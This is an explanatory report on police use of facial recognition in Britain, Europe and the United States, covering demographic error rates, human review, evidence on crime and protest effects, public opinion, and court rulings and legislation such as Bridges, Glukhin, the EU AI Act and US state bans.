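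Records from street use suggest a racial disparity that the tests may be too small to detect. The Met's system wrongly flagged ten people in 2024–25, and eight of them were Black. If 40% of the people passing the cameras had been Black, and everyone had faced the same risk, the chance of eight or more of the ten being Black would have been about 1%. The software may not be the only cause. False matches occur mostly between people of the same demographic group, so a watchlist with many Black people on it puts Black passers-by at greater risk.

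Hit rates varied less by group. At 55, they ranged from 86% for white men to 94% for Black men, which was again not a significant difference. They varied slightly more between filming days, from 84% to 93%.

### The Police National Database

Police searched the national database with older software from the German company Cognitec, and NPL found much larger differences in its results. This table shows the software's false positive rates at two thresholds, and its misses at a third, with a gallery of about 180,000 images.

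| Group | False positives at 0.7 | False positives at 0.8 | Missed at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 71.6% | 9.9% | 9.9% |
| Black men | 26.8% | 0.4% | 17.0% |
| Asian women | 48.0% | 3.0% | 3.1% |
| Asian men | 38.6% | 5.3% | 1.0% |
| White women | 14.9% | 0.1% | 7.9% |
| White men | 8.4% | 0.0% | 9.5% |

Age mattered as well. At 0.8, the false positive rate was 5.2% for people aged 21 to 29 and 0.1% for those over 41.

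When the match threshold rose from 0.7 to 0.8, the gap between the false positive rates for Black and white women shrank from 57 percentage points to 10, but the ratio between them grew from about 5 to about 100. A campaigner could cite the ratio to argue that the disparity had worsened, while a police force could cite the gap to argue that it had improved. At 0.9 there were no false positives, but the software missed 13% of Black people, 9% of white people and 2% of Asian people.

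In a retrospective search, a false match harms the person in the gallery, who may become a suspect. NPL therefore estimated who would wrongly be the top candidate if the probe images matched arrests in England and Wales by ethnicity and sex. Black women account for about 1% of those arrests but would be 9% of the wrong top candidates at a threshold of 0.7. White men would be the largest group, at 29%, because police search for so many of them. NPL's gallery had equal numbers from each group, unlike the real database, so the actual shares will differ.

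People can be in that gallery without a conviction. Liberty's *New Legal Framework for Law Enforcement Use of Biometrics, Facial Recognition* (2026), the human rights group's response to a government consultation, objects that the gallery holds millions of pictures of people police never charged.

Police knew about the bias before the public did. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs ordered a higher threshold to reduce the bias, then reversed the order a month later. Forces had complained about losing leads, because the share of searches returning a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%. Some of the lost matches would have been wrong and others right, but the percentages don't show how many of each.

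The Home Office and the police chiefs would not say which threshold the police were using. But the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the NPL findings gives a hit rate of over 99% at the police setting, and NPL measured 99.0% at 0.8, so the setting was probably 0.8 or lower. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the data regulator's deputy commissioner called it disappointing that nobody had told the regulator earlier. The APCC, which represents elected police commissioners, said there was no evidence of harm in any individual case, but attributed this more to luck than to design. The report of Choudhury's arrest appeared less than three months later.

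### What human reviewers catch

The Home Office's main safeguard is that an operator and then an investigator review each match. Police run about 25,000 searches of the database a month, so even a small reviewer error rate matters. As a hypothetical example, if 10,000 of those searches were for people not in the database and reviewers wrongly accepted a candidate in 1% of them, they would create 100 false leads a month.

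Measured error rates are much higher than 1%, at least on hard tasks. In a 2015 study that Grother cites, David White and colleagues showed people lists of eight candidates from a passport database. Participants made errors on more than half of the lists for adults. Passport officers who used the system every day did no better than students, but specialist examiners did about 20 percentage points better. A later study by Jonathon Phillips and colleagues found that accuracy varied widely even among trained examiners, so an agency needs to test its reviewers as well as train them.

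Reviewing suggested matches is hard because the software has already removed the faces that are easy to reject, leaving the strangers who look most like the probe. Reviewers also tend to defer to an earlier answer, which is called automation bias when the answer comes from a machine. John Howard, Laura Rabbitt and Yevgeniy Sirotin (2020) told volunteers whether a computer or another person had judged two faces to be the same, and the volunteers' own judgements shifted towards that answer. Two officers who see the same suggested match therefore provide less protection against a mistaken match than two who judge the pictures independently.

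### Better software and better procedure

Supporters of the technology reply that the best algorithms now show only small differences between groups, and that bad police work caused many of the known harms. Good evidence supports both points. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) says the database's replacement software, from Idemia, can be set to work accurately with no significant variation between groups. The Office of the Police Chief Scientific Adviser's *Operational testing of facial recognition technology* reports no variation between groups in retrospective searches with the NEC software. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reports that Cognitec's false match rate for the worst-affected group, West African women aged 65 and over, also fell, from 1.9% with a 2018 update to 0.5% with a 2024 version.

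These improvements help only if police install the new software and choose the fairer settings. British forces had a fairer setting on their old software but gave it up because it produced fewer leads. They will face the same pressure with new software if investigators find that a looser threshold solves more cases.

Police procedure explains more of the American arrests than the software does. A call to check Robert Williams's alibi might have prevented his arrest, and comparing Trevis Williams's height with the suspect's would have cleared him. Better software would not have helped Vernau, whom the software identified correctly. But Detroit detectives arrested Robert Williams despite a written warning. The city's 2024 rule is stronger than a warning because it also stops police from going straight from a match to a line-up, which had made one piece of evidence look like two.

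The reply fits Thompson's case least well. Officers could have treated him better and let him go sooner, but they would have avoided the stop only if the software or an officer had told him apart from his brother before anyone approached him.

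## Studies of effects on crime, protest and everyday behaviour

Police forces defend live cameras mainly by pointing to the arrests they produce. Testing whether the cameras also reduce crime requires a comparison with similar places or periods without them. Few researchers have made this comparison, and their results conflict. Effects on protest and other lawful behaviour are even harder to measure, because there is no record of people who decide to stay at home.

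### What an arrest prevents

An arrest prevents crime only if the person would otherwise have stayed free and committed more offences. Suppose cameras lead to 100 arrests, and the courts lock up 30 of those people, each of whom would have committed four offences a year. The cameras prevent about 30 offences if police would otherwise have taken three months to find them, but only about five if police would have found them within two weeks, although the force reports 100 arrests in both cases.

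The count also leaves out people who were never arrested. Some may avoid a street with cameras and commit no crime, while others may commit the same crime a few streets away. The officers waiting for alerts could also have been doing other work that prevents crime.

### Comparing US cities

The most direct evidence on crime comes from the United States. The criminologist Thaddeus Johnson and colleagues, in *Police facial recognition applications and violent crime control in U.S. cities* (2025), studied 268 cities from 1997 to 2020. They used a method called difference-in-differences, which compares the change in cities that adopted the technology with the change in cities that did not:

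effect = (change in adopting cities) − (change in other cities)

If the homicide rate fell from 10 to 8 per 100,000 people in cities that adopted face recognition and from 9 to 8 in cities that did not, the technology's estimated effect would be a reduction of 1 per 100,000. This estimate is valid only if the rate would have fallen by the same amount in both groups without the technology.

Johnson and colleagues found that face recognition reduced homicide and serious violence, with larger reductions in cities that adopted it earlier. Their abstract gives neither the size of the reductions nor a margin of error. They found no increase in racial disparities in arrests for violent offences.

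The result for early adopters is puzzling because those cities spent much of the period using software far less accurate than that of 2018. Perhaps their detectives learnt to use it well, or benefited most when better versions arrived. But early adopters may also have been investing most heavily in policing of every kind. Johnson and colleagues checked that crime had followed similar trends before adoption, which is a useful test, but it can't detect another change that began at about the same time as the face searches.

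Cities also adopted the technology in different years, which can distort the estimate. When a city adopts in 2015, a standard regression partly compares it with cities that adopted in 2005. If crime in those cities is still falling because of face recognition, the benefit in the newer city looks smaller than it is. A method published by Brantly Callaway and Pedro Sant'Anna in 2021 avoids this by comparing each adopter only with places that have not adopted. *Facing the Facts* (Taliaferro, 2025), a University of Virginia paper, applies that method to police face recognition and discusses a possible reason for statistically insignificant results.

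In a University of Chicago thesis, Gao examined crime in Chicago after police there began using face recognition in 2013. Motor vehicle theft was lower when the technology was in use, but Gao found no relationship with seven other types of crime, including homicide and robbery. With eight independent tests at the usual 5% significance level, the chance of at least one false positive is about 34%, so the vehicle theft result could easily be a coincidence.

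An earlier study raises doubts about the finding on race. *Facial recognition systems in policing and racial disparities in arrests*, by Johnson, Johnson and colleagues, compared 1,136 US cities in 2016. Police use of face recognition was associated with higher arrest rates for Black people and lower ones for white people. The researchers adjusted for measured differences between the cities, but a single year of data can't show whether the disparity came before the software. The later study has a stronger design because it follows cities over time, but its reassuring result covers only violent offences. Both findings could be right if the technology widens disparities in arrests for lesser crimes.

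### Cameras without face recognition

Researchers know much more about ordinary CCTV. Piza's (2026) review of the evidence in *Expansion of Police Surveillance Technology* found that cameras reduce overall crime by about 13% relative to comparison areas, with no significant effect on violent crime. Schemes in which staff watched the video live reduced crime by about 15%, while unwatched cameras had no significant effect. Adding police patrols or better street lighting raised the reduction to about 34%.

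Number plate readers are a closer parallel to live face recognition, because they also check everyone who passes against a list. According to Piza, well-designed field experiments consistently find that patrols with plate readers deter no more crime than patrols without them. To test live face recognition in a similar way, police could send the same number of officers to comparable streets and switch on the software in only some of them. If crime fell equally on all the streets, researchers could attribute the fall to the officers rather than the software.

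Police departments also tend to combine technologies, which complicates studies of whole cities. Of 40 large US cities that Piza checked, 25 have real-time crime centres, where staff use camera feeds and other data to direct patrols. In Chicago, crime fell by roughly 3% to 17%, depending on the type of crime, after such centres opened. If a city opened a crime centre and bought face recognition in the same year, it could easily attribute a later fall in crime to the wrong one.

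### Essex, Croydon and South Wales

British evaluations give little evidence that live face recognition affects crime. Matt Bland and Jacob Verrey, of the University of Cambridge, examined accuracy and crime levels in a study of Essex Police deployments between January and June 2025. The campaign group Big Brother Watch (2026) reports that they found no noticeable effect on crime during or after deployments, but its brief account does not give the comparison used or the margin of error.

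A small effect would have been hard to detect. If a town centre normally had four recorded crimes during the hours when a van was there, researchers would need about 115 deployments for an 80% chance of detecting a 13% reduction, even if they knew that normal level exactly. Essex Police had publicly listed 77 deployments by the end of August 2025.

The Essex cameras may also have missed too many people to deter anyone who knew how often they failed. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause* reports that in the Cambridge research, which used paid actors, the system identified only 50.7% of people on the watchlist at a threshold of 55. The National Physical Laboratory's figure of 89% at the same threshold came from footage filmed for an earlier test, so the Cambridge figure may be closer to how the system performed in Essex. But deterrence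 depends on what people believe, and someone who sees a police van may assume that its cameras identify everyone on the watchlist.

Crime in Croydon fell by 10.5% during the six-month pilot compared with the same period a year earlier, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot*. Violence against women and girls fell by 21%. Both figures compare Croydon only with its own earlier figures. If crime had fallen by 8% in similar town centres without the cameras, the cameras could account for at most about 2.5 percentage points of Croydon's overall fall. Police also tend to choose places where crime has recently been high, and an unusually bad year is often followed by a better one whatever the police do. The Met told Statewatch it would include information about the pilot in its annual report, due around October 2026.

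South Wales Police carried out 69 trials between 2017 and 2020. Computer Weekly reports that evaluators from Cardiff University could not quantify any effect on crime prevention.

The government plans to increase the number of live recognition vans in England and Wales from ten to 50, researchers note on the University of Reading research blog. This gives it a chance to run a much better test. If officials chose at random which towns received the vans first, the towns still waiting would form a fair comparison group.

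### Protest in Chinese prefectures

*AI-tocracy*, a 2023 paper by Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman, studies the effect of face recognition on political unrest in China. It compares prefectures, the administrative areas below provinces, that had more and less of the technology. The paper combines a database of news reports, which yielded 9,267 incidents of unrest between 2014 and 2020, with records of almost three million government purchasing contracts.

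They first found that local police bought more face recognition in the quarter after an episode of unrest. The prefectures with the most face recognition are often those that had the most protest to begin with, so someone who looked only at the totals might wrongly conclude that the software causes protests.

The researchers therefore used the weather. People are more likely to gather outdoors in some conditions than in others, and local officials can't choose the weather. The test asks whether favourable weather leads to less additional unrest in prefectures that have already bought more face recognition. In simplified form:

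unrest = a + b × weather + c × technology + d × (weather × technology) + other factors

Here b is the effect of favourable weather in a prefecture without the technology, and d is the change in that effect for each extra unit of technology bought earlier. In an invented example, good weather might raise incidents from 4 to 6 in a prefecture with little face recognition, but only from 4 to 5 in one with a lot, which would make d negative. Beraja and colleagues found a negative d.

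This method accounts for some prefectures always being more restless than others. However, only the weather is random. A prefecture that buys face recognition may also hire more officers or recruit more informants, and either could keep people at home on a sunny day. The researchers checked whether differences in wealth explained the result and concluded that they did not. But police also bought more high-resolution cameras after unrest, so it's difficult to separate the software's effect from that of the cameras. The researchers write that they cannot directly estimate the technology's effect on unrest.

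The news data are another weakness. If officials who buy more surveillance equipment also suppress more news, reported protests could fall while actual protests continued. Purchasing records are also limited, since they show that police paid for a system but not how often they used it.

The study can't distinguish between people who were afraid to protest and people whom police stopped beforehand, as Moscow police did in the metro. Either outcome would suit a government trying to prevent protest. The study is still considerably stronger evidence of an effect than the British crime figures, because it compares many places and uses a source of variation that nobody controls. It is less informative about countries where people face little risk of punishment for joining a march.

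### Lawful acts that people avoid

A chilling effect occurs when people avoid lawful activities, such as joining a demonstration or visiting a clinic or mosque, because they fear the consequences of being watched. Researchers have studied such effects through interviews, experiments and records of behaviour, but each method has an important limitation.

*The Chilling Effects of Surveillance and Human Rights* (Murray, Fussey and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews in Uganda and Zimbabwe and concludes that state surveillance discouraged people from speaking, meeting and organising. A companion paper, *‘I started seeing shadows everywhere’* (Stevens, Fussey, Murray and two co-authors, 2023), describes the experiences of Zimbabweans targeted by surveillance. Digital monitoring there worked alongside older methods such as physical observation. The people interviewed trusted one another less,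 and human rights campaigners found it harder to organise, so the harm reached people whom the state may never have watched.

Interviews can show how fear changes a person's behaviour, including in ways a researcher would not have thought to ask about. But the researchers sought out people with direct experience of surveillance, so the interviews can't establish how common those changes are. People who had abandoned activism altogether may also have been hard to find. The interviews concern surveillance as a whole, so they don't separate the effect of face recognition from that of informants or monitored phones.

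In a 2016 study, Elizabeth Stoycheff reminded a randomly chosen group of participants that the US government monitors online activity, then asked all participants whether they would comment on a Facebook post about air strikes. Among people who thought the monitoring was justified, those who saw the reminder were less willing to express views they believed were unpopular. Because the reminder was assigned at random, it probably caused the difference. But nobody had to post anything, and reading a reminder on a screen is a poor substitute for being filmed at a protest.

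In a 2019 survey of Londoners for the London Policing Ethics Panel, 38% of people aged 16 to 24 said they would stay away from events where police were using live face recognition. The share who would actually stay away is probably lower. Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran reviewed 47 experiments in 2006 and found that when an intervention shifted people's intentions by 0.66 standard deviations, their behaviour shifted by only 0.36.

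Applying this ratio to the 38% would not give a reliable forecast, partly because many of the experiments concerned habits such as exercise. Staying away from a festival takes less effort than starting to run, so the intention may be easier to carry out. Avoiding a station on the way to work is much harder, so a commuter who dislikes the cameras will probably walk past them anyway.

With records of behaviour, researchers don't have to rely on what people say they would do. Jonathon Penney (2016) counted visits to 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects related to terrorism, by readers who didn't know they would be studied. Visits fell by about 20% after June 2013, when Edward Snowden's leaks about US government surveillance became public. However, everyone learnt about the leaks at the same time, so Penney had no unaffected group of readers and had to compare trends across articles. People may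 also have been losing interest in terrorism for other reasons. Reading in private also differs from walking down a street, where strangers can see you even without a camera.

Researchers could run a similar test on live face recognition in Britain. Essex Police normally announce deployments several days in advance, and state that avoiding the cameras is not by itself a reason for officers to approach anyone. Counting pedestrians on announced days and comparable ordinary days would show whether people stay away. Wanted people might stay away too, which would not be a chilling effect, but they are too few to explain a large fall. Some people may take another street to avoid the cameras, so the researchers would need to count there too.

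### Surveys of public opinion

Most people in British surveys accept some police use of face recognition. How many support it depends heavily on what the question describes.

The Home Office's *Public attitudes to police use of facial recognition technology* reports an online survey of 3,920 adults in England and Wales, conducted in January 2025. Respondents came from a panel recruited from a random sample of addresses, which is more representative than a panel anyone can join. For a simple random sample of this size, the margin of error is about 1.6 percentage points. Most respondents accepted police use in at least some circumstances, but this includes anyone who would allow it only to search for a kidnapped child.

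The questionnaire for the Home Office's *Public Attitudes to Police Use of Facial Recognition Technology* began with questions about police and crime before those on face recognition. Thinking about crime first may make people more favourable to a tool for catching criminals, and starting with privacy might make them less so. The Home Office also held a public dialogue, in which people from groups that surveys tend to under-represent heard information and discussed it before giving their views. A dialogue can reveal reasons that a tick-box survey misses, but too few people take part for it to provide an estimate of national support.

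Public acceptance of face recognition depends heavily on its purpose and place. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Beyond face value* (2019) surveyed 4,109 British adults. About 70% thought police should be able to use face recognition in criminal investigations, but 77% were uncomfortable with shops using it to track customers. Majorities were also uncomfortable with its use in schools (67%) and on public transport (61%). Because 55% wanted the government to restrict police use, many respondents evidently supported both police use and limits on it.

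These figures predate most British deployments. King's College London's *Police use of facial recognition technology in the UK*, a survey of more than 2,000 adults in June 2025, asked separately about searches of recorded CCTV and live cameras in public places. This is better than asking about "facial recognition" in general, because a respondent may picture either a detective with a photograph of a murderer or a camera scanning everyone in the high street.

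Two polls from 2026 show the effect of wording. Ipsos' *Public back the use of facial recognition for safer streets* reported public support among 970 adults in February. *Three in five Britons fear being wrongly caught* (McDonald, 2026) described an Opinium poll from three months later, in which more than three in five Britons feared that the technology would wrongly implicate them and almost 60% saw it as a step towards a surveillance state. Opinion needn't have changed between the two polls, because a person can want police to find a violent offender and still worry about being mistaken for one. The margin of error for 970 people is about three points, so the choice of question can easily affect the result more than chance does.

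National support also doesn't show that people in a particular area agree. The Met said most residents of Lewisham, in south London, supported its use of live recognition there, but Computer Weekly reported that the force's own community impact assessment cast doubt on this.

Attitudes differ between countries too. In a study published in 2021, Genia Kostka, Léa Steinacker and Miriam Meckel surveyed 6,633 internet users and found that 67% in China accepted face recognition, compared with 50% in Britain, 48% in the United States and 38% in Germany. The Chinese figure is hard to interpret, because people who fear surveillance may hesitate to criticise it in an online survey. Acceptance also depends on who runs the system. Kay Ritchie and colleagues surveyed more than 3,000 people in Britain, Australia and the United States. They found that Americans were more willing than the others to accept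 the tracking of citizens and private companies' use of face recognition, but trusted the police less with it.

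## What courts and legislatures have decided

In Europe, the main legal test for live face recognition cameras comes from the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds 46 countries, including Britain and every EU member. Article 8 protects private life and allows a public authority to interfere with it only under certain conditions.

The interference must have a basis in law that people can look up and that is precise enough for them to foresee roughly when it will affect them. The law must also contain safeguards against arbitrary decisions. The authority needs a legitimate aim, such as preventing crime, and the interference must be "necessary in a democratic society", which in practice means proportionate to that aim. British courts assess proportionality by asking whether the aim is important enough, whether the measure helps to achieve it, whether something less intrusive would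 do, and whether the benefit outweighs the harm to people's rights.

Most of the evidence on error rates and crime bears on proportionality, so a court that finds the law too vague can decide the case without weighing that evidence. A police force that loses on vagueness can then rewrite its policy and resume using the same cameras. Judges apply nearly the same test to freedom of expression (Article 10) and freedom of assembly (Article 11).

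### Bridges v South Wales Police

Ed Bridges, who lives in Cardiff, believed that South Wales Police had scanned his face while he was Christmas shopping in 2017 and again at a protest in 2018. He wasn't on a watchlist, and no officer stopped him. The High Court ruled against him in September 2019. The Law Gazette reported that Lord Justice Singh then gave him permission to appeal, because he had a "real prospect of success" on all his grounds.

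In August 2020 the Court of Appeal decided three of his five grounds in his favour. The most important concerned the clarity of the law. The force's policy left officers too free to decide whom to look for and where. It allowed watchlists to include people "where intelligence is required", which might cover almost anyone, and set no real limits on where the van could go. The judges accepted that a published police policy could provide the missing rules if it was specific enough, without a new Act of Parliament.

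The force's data protection assessment was also defective, because it assumed that the deployments did not breach Article 8. The force had failed in its duty to consider equality as well, since it did not know whether the software was biased by race or sex and had never taken reasonable steps to find out. The manufacturer would not disclose details of its training data, but the court held that this did not release the police from their duty. The court made no finding that the software was biased.

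Bridges lost on proportionality. He wanted the court to count the effect on everyone whose face the cameras had scanned. The judges thought the effect on him was negligible, and held that it did not gain weight because many other people experienced it too. On that reasoning, scanning millions of faces a year adds very little to the legal case against a police force. The court had already found the deployments unlawful, so it didn't strictly need to decide this point, and a later court could reconsider it.

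### Glukhin v Russia

The European Court of Human Rights gave proportionality much more weight in July 2023, when it ruled unanimously that Russia had violated the Moscow metro protester Nikolay Glukhin's rights to private life and free expression.

Glukhin first had to show that police had used face recognition. Russian law did not require them to record the searches or tell him about them. The judges accepted his account because the police had found him within days, the government offered no other explanation, and it did not explicitly deny using the software. If courts refused to draw such inferences, a government could defeat most claims about covert identification by keeping no records.

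The judges strongly doubted that Russian law was clear enough, since it let police process face data in connection with any kind of court case. But they based their decision on necessity. Glukhin had protested peacefully, and his offence was minor. The judges considered identifying him from online pictures a serious intrusion, and using live cameras to find and arrest him a worse one. The court said live face recognition requires the highest level of justification.

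Russia had left the Convention system in September 2022, but the court could still rule on events from 2019. It awarded Glukhin €9,800 in damages. Russia no longer complies with such judgments, so the ruling matters more in the countries that remain in the system.

The judgments in Glukhin and Bridges are compatible, although they describe the technology differently. In Glukhin, Russian police identified a man because of his protest and then prosecuted him for it. In Bridges, Welsh police scanned a passer-by, found no match and deleted his data. Neither judgment decides whether police may scan a large, peaceful demonstration for a few people wanted for violent crimes.

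### Thompson and Carlo v Metropolitan Police

Shaun Thompson, whom the Met's cameras had misidentified as his brother, and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, began their challenge in May 2024. Carlo told the court that she had avoided protests and other public events because of the cameras.

The Met changed its policy before the case reached a hearing. According to Big Brother Watch's *Facial recognition fight support the appeal*, the Commissioner accepted that parts of the old policy were not "clearly expressed" and could be read as permissive. The September 2024 policy dropped broad watchlist categories such as victims and the associates of others listed. The Met also paid Thompson a settlement for the stop. The judges therefore had to assess only the newer, tighter policy.

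Thompson and Carlo accepted that the police have the power to use live face recognition but argued that the policy gave officers too much choice about where to use it, why, and against whom. The High Court of Justice dismissed the claim on 21 April 2026.

The policy allows live recognition in three situations: at hotspots for crime or missing people, to protect major events and important sites, and where specific intelligence suggests a wanted person is likely to be at a particular place. It also lists who can go on a watchlist and requires senior approval. The judges held that these limits together prevent arbitrary decisions and provide the criteria missing in Bridges.

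Much of the argument was about crime hotspots. William Page, who teaches law at Birmingham, explains on the legal blog Inforrm that the Met lays a grid of hexagons over London and scores each one using three years of crime data. A hexagon in the top 25% for its police district counts as a hotspot. Because hexagons are ranked within each district, even the district with the least crime has hotspots, and a general fall in crime would not reduce their number.

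Officers can also draw on "operational experience" when they identify hotspots. Thompson and Carlo called this too subjective. The judges read it as the accumulated, evidence-based knowledge of the whole force and said the decision process was "a far cry" from one officer's hunch.

The claimants, Thompson and Carlo, had commissioned expert reports from Professor Utley on how much of London the policy covered and how well the cameras worked. The judges refused to admit the reports because neither subject would settle whether the rules were clear. A clear policy can still allow cameras in most of a city. Whether a policy should allow that is a question of proportionality, and the claimants did not argue that this one was disproportionate. They also brought no claim under the equality duty that had helped Bridges.

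The court said explicitly that it was not judging the merits of the technology, so the judgment doesn't establish that scanning millions of Londoners is necessary or that the benefits justify it. The court also declined to consider how the policy would apply to permanent cameras like those in Croydon, calling this speculation. The claimants pointed to two watchlists of identical size as a sign that the Met had reused one list in different places. The judges accepted that this might have happened, but a breach of the policy would not make the policy unlawful.

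Carlo said that both claimants planned to appeal, according to Local Government Lawyer's *High Court upholds Metropolitan Police live facial recognition policy*. Big Brother Watch has been raising money for an appeal by Thompson. No ruling on permission to appeal had been reported by early December 2026, so the High Court's decision stands.

### The EU's ban on live police use

The European Union has set limits by legislation. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, has since 2 February 2025 prohibited police from using "real-time remote biometric identification" in publicly accessible spaces. "Remote" means that the person takes no active part, which describes almost everyone who walks past a street camera. The ban has exceptions for three purposes:

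- searching for particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, and for missing people
- preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack
- finding a suspect or offender in a case involving one of 16 listed types of crime, such as murder, rape or armed robbery, if the maximum sentence is at least four years

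Many people on British watchlists would fall outside these exceptions. Police in an EU country could not use live face recognition to look for a shoplifter or someone who had missed a hearing over a minor offence. Routine checks on registered sex offenders, which account for many alerts in England, would probably be unlawful too.

Even for a permitted purpose, police need prior authorisation from a judge or an independent authority, with limits on time, place and the people sought. In an emergency they can start without it, but they must apply within 24 hours. If it is refused, they must stop and delete the data. They must also assess the effect on fundamental rights and register the system. A country must pass its own law before its police can use any of the exceptions, and it can allow fewer of them or none.

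France's 2023 law for the Paris Olympics went further than the Act. It let police test software that detects events such as crowd surges and abandoned bags, but it prohibited face recognition.

### Looser rules for recorded images

The AI Act treats retrospective searches as high-risk but doesn't ban them. When police search recordings for a particular suspect or convicted person, they must obtain authorisation beforehand or within 48 hours. They don't need it for the initial identification of a possible suspect based on facts directly linked to a crime. A detective with a CCTV still of an unknown burglar can therefore search a gallery without asking a judge. This is the most common kind of police face search, and it led to most of the known wrongful arrests linked to face recognition in the United States.

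The Act forbids untargeted searches with no link to an offence, a threat or a missing person. It also forbids decisions based solely on a match if they have adverse legal effects on someone. Robert Williams's arrest might have technically complied with the second rule, because the Detroit police also had a witness who had picked him from a line-up.

The Act counts searches made after "limited short delays" as real time, to stop police from evading the ban on live use by waiting a few minutes before each search. It doesn't specify how long a delay must be before a search becomes retrospective.

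In March 2025 Hungary's parliament passed a law that allowed police to ban Pride marches and to use face recognition to identify people who attended a banned event. The maximum fine for attending was 200,000 forints, about €500. Police could send pictures to a state institute for comparison with official photographs, so they did not need cameras that raise instant alerts. The AI Act prohibited this if it happened quickly enough to count as real time, because attending a march is not on the list of serious crimes. Later comparisons fell under the looser rules, and Hungary could argue that the Act allowed them. The Convention applies in either case, and identifying peaceful marchers in order to fine them is difficult to reconcile with the ruling in Glukhin's favour.

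Tens of thousands of people marched in Budapest that June despite the law. Police later said they would not act against the marchers, so no court had to decide which category the searches belonged to.

The requirements for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest for systems of this kind. The proposal left the ban on live police use in place.

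The EU AI Act's ban on live face recognition in public places covers only law enforcement. Shops are instead subject to data protection law, which generally prohibits using face data to identify people without explicit consent or another specific legal ground. In 2021 the Spanish regulator fined the supermarket chain Mercadona about €2.5 million for using live recognition to look for people whom courts had barred from its stores. The AI Act also prohibits anyone, including private companies, from building a face recognition database by indiscriminately scraping pictures from the internet or CCTV. Clearview built its gallery by scraping the internet.

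### Britain's proposed law

Britain has no law specific to face recognition. Police rely on their general common law powers and on data protection, human rights and equality law, as the industry body techUK explains in *Home Office launches consultation on legal framework for police use*. The rules for the three modes of police use come mostly from guidance and each force's own policy.

On 4 November 2026 the government announced that it would legislate. In its response to a public consultation, it promises specific powers and duties for police and other public bodies, and a new independent oversight body that would take over and expand the work of existing ones. According to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), the new body could in extreme cases ask a court for an injunction to stop a force using the technology. All systems would need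 independent testing for bias by age, sex and race. The government would also write a binding code of practice for police.

The same announcement says that police could use face recognition only when they believe wanted people "could be present in an area". In a city the size of London, that is nearly always true. The Met's own policy requires that the person is likely to be at the location when a search is based on intelligence, but it does not apply that condition to crime hotspots. Routine scanning of hotspots might continue almost unchanged under "could", but it would become much harder to justify if Parliament wrote "likely" into the law for every deployment.

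The framework would apply in England and Wales and also cover some safeguarding work by public bodies, according to EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026). That could include councils' use of cameras to search for vulnerable people, as in North Tyneside.

Businesses would get a separate code. At present, a person who passes a police van and then enters a supermarket may be scanned by two live systems under different rules. Page explains in an earlier post on Inforrm that police can use face data only for law enforcement purposes, such as investigating crime or protecting public security. A shop can rely on a "substantial public interest" in preventing "unlawful acts", which include civil wrongs as well as crimes. Some businesses have used this ground to remove people who broke the rules of the premises, or to list people they call troublemakers.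 Page proposes limiting all live recognition in public places to law enforcement purposes, whoever runs the cameras. The government has promised consistency between the two sectors, but this may turn out to be weaker than Page's proposal.

William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, who oversees police use of these technologies, welcomed the plan but listed what it leaves out. In his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he asks how the law will define necessity and proportionality, who will decide whether a particular use is acceptable, how anyone will enforce the code for businesses, and whether the new body will have enough money. He also asks which safeguards will be in the Act and which will be in the code. Ministers can usually change a code more easily than an Act.

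Computer Weekly's *Civil society* reports that the King's Speech in May 2026 placed the framework in a Police Reform Bill. On 17 November, Webster was still waiting for the government to introduce the bill in Parliament. On 25 November, the Home Affairs Committee announced an inquiry into police technology, including live recognition and possible bias (*New inquiry*, 2026). British courts are still deciding how far existing data protection law applies to foreign companies. The Court of Appeal was due to hear Clearview's case in October 2026, according to Crane's *Six members of 11KBW in the Court of Appeal on territorial scope* (2026).

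### American bans and warrant rules

The United States has no federal law specifically governing police face recognition. In May 2019 San Francisco became the first large US city to ban police and other city agencies from using the technology. Oakland, Boston and others followed. In 2020 Portland, Oregon, also banned private businesses from using it in places open to the public, such as shops and restaurants.

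A city's ban binds only those under its authority, so Boston's does not stop a federal immigration officer from using Mobile Fortify there. Police can also get round a ban. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that officers in San Francisco and Austin had asked neighbouring forces to run searches for them.

Several states have limited police searches without banning them:

| State | Main rule |
|---|---|
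| Washington (2020) | Police need a warrant for live identification or continuous tracking, except in emergencies and some searches for missing people |
| Massachusetts (2020) | Police need a court order for most searches, but only have to show that the result would be relevant to an investigation |
| Maine (2021) | Most government use is illegal, with an exception for investigating serious crimes through designated agencies |
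| Montana (2023) | Police need a warrant for most searches, and continuous surveillance of faces in public is illegal |

Washington's warrant rule would stop routine live scanning of a street, because police would have to justify the search to a judge in advance. It restricts detectives' searches of old footage much less. Massachusetts regulates those searches, but sets a lower standard than the "probable cause" needed for a warrant.

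Some places have reversed their bans or let them expire. New Orleans banned police use of face recognition in December 2020 and allowed it again for violent crimes in July 2022. Virginia in effect banned it for local police in 2021 and replaced the ban a year later with a list of permitted uses. California's ban on face recognition in police body cameras expired at the start of 2023, and legislators did not renew it.

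Virginia's new law requires the software to have scored at least 98% "true positives" in a NIST test, with little variation between demographic groups. The requirement sets no limit on false matches, and an algorithm can reach 98% on frontal mugshots while missing far more people in poor CCTV pictures. The law also forbids police to use the software to track an identified person through public spaces in real time.

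### The Fourth Amendment

The Supreme Court has never decided whether face recognition counts as a search under the Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable searches. If it does, police would usually need a warrant to use it. A constitutional rule would apply to federal agents and local police across the country.

Older US Supreme Court cases favour the police. In 1967 the court said that the Fourth Amendment does not protect what a person knowingly exposes to the public, and in 1973 it said that nobody can reasonably expect "his face will be a mystery to the world". If an officer may recognise a pedestrian from a wanted poster, using software to compare the pedestrian's photograph with a gallery seems to be a faster way of doing the same thing.

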